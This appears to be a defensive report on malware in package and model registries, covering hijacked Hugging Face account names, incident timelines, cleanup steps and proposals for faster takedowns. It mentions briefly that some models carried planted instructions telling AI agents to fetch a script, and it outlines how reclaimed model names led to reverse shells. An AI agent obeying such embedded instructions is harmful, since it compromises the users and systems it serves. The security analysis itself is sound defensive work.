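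The same thing can happen on Hugging Face when a user deletes an account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, still offered models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered some of the old account names and uploaded models that opened a reverse shell. When they deployed those models through the cloud services, they gained access to the environments running them.

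Trying to load a deleted model normally produces an error, so its users notice that something is wrong. A model that its owner has moved to another account is riskier. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs load the attacker's model.

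After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose authors had disappeared, and it now blocks those models from being deployed. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim. Developers can protect themselves by specifying a model's exact revision as well as its name, since an attacker's new repository won't contain that revision.

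Unit 42 studied accounts that their owners had deleted. It is unclear whether Hugging Face also frees the names of accounts it bans for malware.

### Lost evidence

Deleting a malicious artifact protects new users, but people who have already installed it need to know which files it read and where it sent them. Deletion makes this harder to find out, because the best way is often to examine the code. Quarantine is better in this respect because PyPI keeps the files.

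To assemble a large collection of malicious packages, Zhou and colleagues searched 23 mirrors of npm, PyPI and RubyGems for packages that the registries had removed. They obtained the files for only 9,003 of the 23,425 packages on their list. For the other 62%, they had just a name and a version.

Security companies often have copies, but Zhou and colleagues report that many treat them as valuable assets and don't share them. The researchers could obtain 642 of 7,311 packages from one company, Phylum, and none of the 664 that Socket had named. Outdated mirrors, which endanger ordinary users, are therefore one of the few places where outsiders can still study old malware.

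Missing files also make mistakes harder to correct. Zhou and colleagues couldn't inspect every package, so they assumed that a package was malicious if the registry had removed it. If a registry had wrongly removed a harmless package, their collection could have listed it as malicious.

Some evidence was never on the registry. The timdedid models contained instructions for AI agents to download a script from a website, and Düzgün couldn't recover that script. Copies of the models survive, but anyone whose agent ran the script has no public analysis of it to consult.

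### Steps for someone who installed a removed artifact

A removal notice doesn't clean an infected machine. The right response depends on what the malware did, but the following order suits most cases.

1. Confirm the match. Compare the version or file hash with the advisory or the researcher's report. Search caches, lock files, container images and model folders as well as the machine itself, and use the hash to find files that somebody has renamed.

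2. Work out whether the malicious code ran. Installing the package is enough for most PyPI malware, whereas the Mir2k trojan needed somebody to run the printed command. KIberblick lists traces to look for but warns that finding none doesn't prove that nothing happened, so anyone in doubt should assume that the code ran.

3. Disconnect the machine and keep the evidence. At a company, this is also the time to call the security team. ThreatRoundup advises users to delete the infected models, while KIberblick advises them to wait until they know whether anyone needs the files as evidence. Waiting is better if somebody is going to investigate, as long as nobody opens the files. Users also shouldn't try to stop the Mir2k trojan by ending its process, because that crashes Windows.

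4. Replace everything the malware could have stolen, working from a clean device. That means changing passwords, revoking access tokens and keys, signing out of all active sessions, and moving any cryptocurrency to a new wallet. Changing passwords alone isn't enough. A stolen session cookie, which keeps a browser logged in, can let an attacker get past two-factor authentication, as AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* notes in its summary of HiddenLayer's advice on the fake Privacy Filter.

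5. Check what the attacker did with the stolen credentials. A package maintainer should look for releases that nobody on the project made, since the LiteLLM and telnyx hijacks both began with leaked publishing tokens. A company should review its cloud accounts and find out quickly whether data protection law requires it to report a breach.

6. Wipe the machine and reinstall its operating system once the evidence is safe. Deleting the package or model doesn't remove other programs that the malware installed. The Mir2k trojan, for example, sets up a scheduled task that restarts it every ten minutes.

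7. Remove the artifact from every cache, lock file and container image before rebuilding anything. Otherwise, the clean machine may install the same malware again.

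## What faster coordination between detectors and registries would require

Fewer people would have to wipe their machines if malware spent less time on the registries. Better scanners could detect it sooner, but the finding still has to reach a registry, whose staff may be asleep, unsure or unable to block one bad release without blocking the good ones. Seven changes would help shorten the delay between detection and removal.

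| Change | Delay it would shorten | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts between registries | A second registry discovers the same campaign for itself | Registries' security staff |
| Reversible blocking of one release or file | Staff hesitate to block a popular project | PyPI and the model hubs |
| Night and weekend cover | Reports wait for somebody to open them | Every registry |
| A common report format | Reporters and staff repeat each other's work | Registries and detection firms |
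| Shared vetting of reporters | A registry has to assess an unfamiliar reporter | Registries, or an organisation they trust |
| Shared identifiers for models and skills | Copies stay up on other accounts and hubs | Model hubs, skill registries and advisory databases |
| Quick appeals | Staff wait for near-certainty before blocking | Registries that block uploads |

### A worm on two registries

On 23 September 2026, somebody published malicious versions of two packages from MemTensor, a company whose MemOS software gives AI agents a memory. One was an npm plugin and the other was MemoryOS on PyPI. Both carried sckit, a worm that stole credentials for npm, PyPI, Hugging Face and cloud services, and could use the stolen tokens to publish infected packages. But researchers had found no infected packages beyond MemTensor's two, according to Antipov (2026) in *Один червь одновременно захватил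 npm и PyPI*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September, 02:23 to 05:55 | The malicious versions appear on npm and PyPI |
| 23 September, 09:16 | Socket publishes a post naming both packages |
| 23 September, later | PyPI has quarantined MemoryOS, but npm still offers the malicious plugin |
| By 28 September | npm has removed the malicious versions, and PyPI offers the last clean MemoryOS again |

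*首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), a summary of foreign press reports, gives the upload times. Socket's post is *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026). The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports the difference between the registries. It links to Socket's post, so it must have been published later. By then, the malicious npm versions had been available for at least three hours and 21 minutes.

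Neither registry seems to have disclosed the time it received its first report. npm may have acted an hour after PyPI or several days after.

An alert from PyPI might not have helped. Socket's post had listed the malicious versions since 09:16, so if npm's staff had seen it, they lacked time or certainty rather than information. But PyPI's alert would have carried more weight than a company's blog post, because another registry had already decided to act. It could also have included sckit's hash and the address it sent stolen data to, which npm could have used to search for other infected packages and reject new ones.

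An alert would have had to arrive within about three and a half hours of the first upload to prevent the later ones. If a registry had acted on the first malicious version as quickly as PyPI acted on LiteLLM, it would have contained that version at 04:55, an hour before the last upload. That timing is optimistic because MemTensor's packages probably have far fewer users to notice a problem.

The campaign that reached LiteLLM in March left detectors and registries more time to coordinate. Attackers compromised the Trivy scanner on 19 March, and Eriksen detected a related worm on npm the next evening (*TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, 2026). LiteLLM followed on 24 March and telnyx on 27 March, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

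GitHub hosts the automated workflows of many Python projects. It could have searched the public workflows for the compromised version of Trivy and sent PyPI a list of projects whose publishing tokens might have leaked. PyPI could then have revoked those tokens before attackers used them. GitHub already does something similar for simpler leaks. When a PyPI token appears in public code on GitHub, GitHub notifies PyPI, which revokes the token.

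The strongest objection to alerts is that they would spread mistakes too. If npm had automatically copied every PyPI quarantine, one wrong accusation would have blocked a publisher on both registries. An alert should therefore prompt the second registry to investigate immediately, and perhaps to hold new uploads from the same publisher, but it should not remove anything automatically. The software would cost little compared with keeping someone on duty at each registry at all hours to read the alerts.

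These campaigns also move too quickly for a weekly mailing list to be of any use. In May an attacker published 401 malicious versions within five hours, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages*. In August, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* described malware that could republish itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI.

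### Blocking one release

The MemTensor hijack also showed that quarantining a whole project blocks its clean versions. The Hacker News advised users to go back to MemoryOS 2.0.33, the last clean version, but PyPI had the entire project in quarantine at the time, so an ordinary `pip install` would have failed.

npm can remove a single version, and PyPI could build a reversible equivalent by leaving only the suspect release out of the listing that installers read. Hijacks are no longer rare enough to justify postponing it.

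If a registry blocks only one release, the attacker can publish another. The malicious versions of the npm plugin were 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25, with clean versions between them. 林 suggests that the attacker was testing the malware. If npm had blocked only 0.1.21, the other two would still have appeared. A release-level quarantine therefore also needs to freeze new uploads to the project, while leaving the older releases installable.

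Administrators also need to know that those older releases are unchanged. Hopper (2026) reported in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* that, at a summit in May 2026, PyPI's safety engineer proposed locking each release after seven days. PyPI now prohibits adding files to a release after 14 days, which provides much of that protection.

Hugging Face would have to block a revision or a file rather than a release. That would help an honest owner if an attacker had used their account to alter one file, but it would help little with a repository that was malicious from the start.

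### Nights and weekends

The March worm on npm appeared at 20:45 UTC on a Friday, and Eriksen listed 47 affected packages. Somebody published a malicious version of jscrambler, a tool that disguises JavaScript code, on Saturday, July 11, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026).

Registries need weekend cover even if attackers choose their days at random, because two days in seven fall on a weekend. A commenter in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) argued that attackers often choose Fridays because nobody is watching. That is plausible, but the hijacks of LiteLLM and agent-framework happened on Tuesdays and MemTensor's on a Wednesday, and three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

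Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. PyPI would struggle to justify that on workload alone. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counted more than 2,800 malware reports in roughly a year, or about eight a day. If each report took a minute, the person on duty would spend less than ten minutes a day on them.

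Several registries could share an on-call rota instead. The person on duty would need permission to quarantine projects on registries that do not employ them, and an attacker who took over that person's account could block popular software. That risk is serious, but limiting the account to a few quarantines per shift would reduce it. Each registry's own administrators would still make every deletion and could reverse any mistaken quarantine in the morning. Automatic quarantine covers some of the same hours more cheaply, provided that trusted reporters are awake to submit reports.

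### Reports that software can read, and who may send them

A researcher who finds the same malware on PyPI, npm and Hugging Face has to describe it three times, and Hugging Face's reporting menu has no option for malware. A common report format could include the artifact's name, its exact versions or revisions, the file hashes, the location of the harmful lines, and when the reporter's scanner first flagged it. The OSV format for advisories already covers the name and the versions or revisions.

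PyPI's API for vetted reporters is a start, although PyPI (2024) offered applicants the details through a private repository. Publishing a specification would take little effort, but GitHub and Hugging Face would then have to adapt their own systems to accept it, and neither has much to gain from adapting until the other does too.

A common report format would let software combine duplicates, match reports from different registries and start a quarantine. This would help more than faster reading, which would save little time at PyPI because most reports there already took under a minute.

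An easier reporting process would also make it easier to file bad reports. Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories* estimates that a false-positive rate of 5% would give administrators thousands of packages to inspect each week. The article is older and based partly on interviews with people who had worked on PyPI's abandoned scanner. If every company with a scanner forwarded its raw alerts, administrators would take longer to reach the true reports.

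Registries could accept automated reports only from vetted reporters. PyPI already vets reporters, but a researcher it trusts may have to earn that trust again at other registries. Neither GitHub nor Hugging Face appears to publish a comparable scheme. The Open Source Security Foundation, which already collects malware records, could keep a shared count of how many reports from each reporter registries had confirmed or rejected. A reporter with 300 confirmed reports and no mistakes probably has an error rate below about 1%.

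A stolen reporter account or a careless reporter could trigger quarantines on several registries at once. Registries would avoid most of this risk if they shared each reporter's history but decided individually how much weight to give a report.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent. A national regulator can designate an organisation as a "trusted flagger", and platforms must then give its notices priority, though they don't have to remove what it reports. A shared scheme for malware should work in roughly the same way.

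### Identifying malicious models and skills

GitHub's alerts about malicious dependencies covered eight package registries by September, according to Cyber Security News' *GitHub Expands Supply Chain Malware Detection From npm to 8 Package Registries* (2026). The list includes npm, PyPI and RubyGems, but no model hub or skill registry.

One obstacle is naming malicious artifacts precisely. A usable identifier for a model would combine the hub, the repository, the exact revision and the hash of each harmful file. Package URL, a standard for naming software, already has a format for Hugging Face models that can include the revision. An identifier for a skill would need a hash of its instruction file as well as its scripts.

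Recording the hashes of malicious files would take modest effort, because anyone with a file can compute its hash. The advisory databases would have to accept these new records, and Hugging Face, Ollama and ClawHub would have to check uploads against them.

An attacker can avoid an exact hash match by changing one byte, so a shared list of hashes would catch only unaltered copies, such as the poisoned model that stayed on Ollama after Hugging Face disabled it. The list also wouldn't catch a skill that fetches its harmful instructions from a website, unless it included the website's address.

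Even an exact match with known malware helps only if the registry checks for it. In September, four npm packages carried a malicious file with the same hash as one from a May attack that had produced 639 malicious versions in an hour. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the packages got past npm's scan before publication. npm had used a similar check before, blocking uploads that contained known traces of an earlier worm, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). GitHub hasn't explained why the May file got through in September.

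### Scanning before publication or acting afterwards

OpenSourceMalware has doubts about npm's scanner but calls scanning before publication the right approach, because a package that nobody can install harms nobody. Only the registry can run such a scan, and it protects everyone rather than just the people who set up cooldowns or company filters.

The argument against faster blocking is that it could stop legitimate releases. npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, according to GitHub, so wrongly blocking 1% would stop about 300 legitimate releases daily. In interviews for the Chainguard article, people from PyPI said they wanted a false-positive rate of "effectively zero". The three scanners tested for that article raised alerts on between 15% and 97% of harmless packages.

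Detectors have improved since then. Toda and Mori's detector wrongly flagged 0.08% of harmless packages on PyPI. At npm's volume, that rate would mean about 24 false alarms a day, which a small team could review. False alarms are therefore now a reason to have reviewers rather than to let everything through.

OpenSourceMalware expects npm's quick scan to catch known malware and crude password theft, but to miss a package that is clean at first and turns malicious three weeks later, or one whose code waits for a trigger. It argues that five minutes is too short to run a package and watch how it behaves. But npm can hold a doubtful package for longer, and GitHub already warns that some scans take 15 minutes or more.

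Nobody outside GitHub can calculate how much malware npm's scan catches without knowing how many packages it blocks. The scan's public record looks poor because the August flood, the four packages with the May worm and the three malicious MemTensor versions all appeared after GitHub announced it. But that record includes only the malware that got through. If the scan had blocked 10,000 malicious packages in the same period, none of them would have appeared on npm.

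Some malware will always pass a scan before publication, so registries still need to act quickly afterwards. But scanning first should leave staff with fewer crude packages to handle and more time for hijacks. On the present evidence, it is worth keeping at npm, and PyPI would benefit from a version that held only the most suspicious uploads.

PyPI would first need somewhere to hold uploads before publishing them. A proposed standard, PEP 694, would let maintainers upload files to a hidden draft, test it and then publish everything together. The draft would also give scanners time to check the files. Hopper didn't expect this feature before 2027.

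npm already has a related option called staged publishing, in which a maintainer must approve each release with a second proof of identity. The attacker in the MemTensor case got the publishing tokens from the company's automated release system, so a separate human approval would probably have stopped the npm versions. However, staged publishing is optional, as GitHub (2026) notes, and the projects that most need it may be the last to turn it on.

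Some developers think neither scanning nor waiting addresses the real problem, and want authors to sign their packages with a private key. A commenter quoted by InfoQ replied that a compromised release system would sign malware too. The August worm supports this reply, since Endor Labs found that the infected npm package carried valid proof of where it had been built. A key kept off the release system would be harder to steal, but the maintainer would have to use it by hand for every release.

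### Appeals

A quick appeal process indirectly speeds up containment, because staff who can correct a wrong block within an hour can block on weaker evidence. If a correction takes a week, they have to be nearly certain before blocking, and real malware stays up while they check.

GitHub has not announced a deadline for deciding npm appeals, so a maintainer trying to release an urgent security fix on a Friday might have to wait all weekend.

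Registries can more easily offer quick appeals if detection has a low error rate. If every wrongly blocked publisher appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, npm would face 300 appeals and 50 hours of work a day at a 1% error rate, compared with 24 appeals and four hours at 0.08%.

Attackers can appeal too, and they would learn from a detailed answer what to change. Staff could reduce this problem by giving the general reason for a block without naming the rule that triggered it. They could also handle appeals from long-established publishers first, though the person appealing may be an attacker who has hijacked the account. Registries should therefore confirm the publisher's identity before releasing anything from a popular project.

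### What detection firms gain from knowing first

A company that sells malware protection benefits when its customers are safe and everyone else is exposed, so it has a commercial reason to block a malicious package for its customers at once but less reason to report it quickly to the registry.

JFrog advertised that customers who had turned on a waiting period for new packages had "no exposure window" in one of this year's npm and PyPI attacks. The waiting period would have kept those customers safe whether or not JFrog had told the registries promptly, so the advertisement isn't evidence that JFrog kept anything back.

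Chainguard describes a trade in which PyPI gets good reports without running its own scanners, and security firms get favourable publicity for finding malware. This gives firms a reason not to wait, because a competitor may take the credit. Aikido, SafeDep, Socket and StepSecurity all published analyses of the MemTensor packages, which suggests strong competition.

There is little evidence on how fast firms report. HiddenLayer reported the fake Privacy Filter the afternoon it found it, but it is unclear when Datadog reported the npm campaign that lasted about two weeks. Two cases aren't enough to judge the industry, and no public dataset seems to record both the time of a firm's first alert and the time of its report.

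A firm that delays a report isn't necessarily being selfish. Most scanners produce false alarms, and a firm that forwards alerts without checking them leaves that work to the registry. It is useful to distinguish the time an analyst needs to confirm an alert from any time that passes afterward.

Registries could ask trusted reporters to include the times of the first alert and of confirmation in each report, and then publish each firm's typical delay. Firms might lie about the times, but customers who received a warning would have their own dated copy. A firm that regularly warned its customers a day before it told the registry would risk being caught and losing its status as a trusted reporter.

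### Who pays

PyPI delivered 1.92 exabytes of data in 2025. According to Hopper, Mike Fiedler is its only full-time safety employee and handles reports with a few volunteers. A second security specialist, Seth Larson, works for the Python Software Foundation as a whole. PyPI says both jobs depend on support from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security.

Grants also pay for other security work. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, paid for a recent outside audit of PyPI's code, and Alpha-Omega's support gave Fiedler time to fix what the auditors found. Fiedler describes both in *The Python Package Index has Completed its Second Audit*. This arrangement has produced good results, but it depends on grants that can end and on a single employee who could fall ill or resign. Meanwhile the work is growing. Larson reported more than 900 new projects a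 day in the spring, compared with about 360 a day in 2025.

GitHub and Hugging Face have far more money, yet neither appears to disclose how many people review malware reports. GitHub's July summary of its new npm defences, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, contains no staff numbers or removal times. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether npm's slower removals come from too few reviewers, cautious rules or reports that never reached the right person.

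The companies that rely on PyPI could pay for more PyPI staff. Four or five more salaries would be a small cost for an industry that installs LiteLLM alone 15 to 20 million times a week. But each company benefits whether or not it contributes, so most can leave others to pay.

### What registries should publish

OpenSourceMalware claims that npm still hosts thousands of malicious packages that credible researchers have reported. GitHub may have good reasons for leaving some of them up, or the number may be wrong. Outsiders can't check, because npm doesn't publish the reports or their outcomes.

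For each confirmed case, a registry should publish the artifact's name and hash, when it was uploaded, when it was first reported, when normal downloads stopped and when staff removed it. The registry should also state whether software or a person ordered the block. It should publish how many reports it rejected and how many are still open, because otherwise it could improve its figures by leaving difficult reports unanswered.

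Publishing these times would take little work, since the registry's software must already record most of them. The main objection is that attackers would learn when staff are slow, but they can already guess that weekends are slower, and publishing the cases three months late would hide any current gaps in staffing.

The EU has built a similar system for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms submit each moderation decision to a public database, along with the dates of the post and the decision. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used this database to measure how long illegal posts stayed up on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat during 2024. It found delays of several days to weeks, and in some cases up to a year.

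Outsiders carried out the audit of about 512,000 decisions without the platforms' help. Nobody could do the same for npm or Hugging Face today. Truong and colleagues also simulated how posts spread and found that removing them within hours sharply reduced how many people saw them, while removing them after a couple of weeks made almost no difference. Those results depend on users resharing posts, so they don't transfer to packages, which build systems install automatically.

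The database has gaps that registries could avoid. The audit measured how long each post stayed online, but couldn't separate the time before a report from the time the platform took to respond. Platforms publish response times elsewhere, mostly as totals. They also choose how to classify their decisions and attribute more than 99% of them to violations of their own terms rather than to illegality, so the audit probably missed much illegal content. The researchers left out X because its data looked suspicious, and discarded 2,949 TikTok records that gave the posting date as 1 January 2000.

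Registries should also publish individual cases, not only an average, because an average that fits most malware can hide the worst cases. For their simulation, Truong and colleagues summarised each platform's delays with a curve in which the share of posts still online after time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the average delay. If τ were two days for a registry, about 3% of malicious packages would remain after a week and practically none after a month. Yet the package that stole Amazon credentials stayed on PyPI for more than three years.

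The EU's Cyber Resilience Act won't require registries to publish any of this. Its reporting duties, due to apply from 11 September 2026, fall mainly on manufacturers of software and connected devices. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A hijack that puts malware into a commercial product could trigger this duty, but the warning goes to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to npm or PyPI.

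Under the Act's introductory text, merely hosting software in an open repository or package manager doesn't count as placing it on the market, so an ordinary malicious upload seems to create no reporting duty for the registry. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use has lighter duties, and the Python Software Foundation might therefore have to report a break-in to systems it provides for developing such software. That report would go to the authorities, and the public might never see the times.
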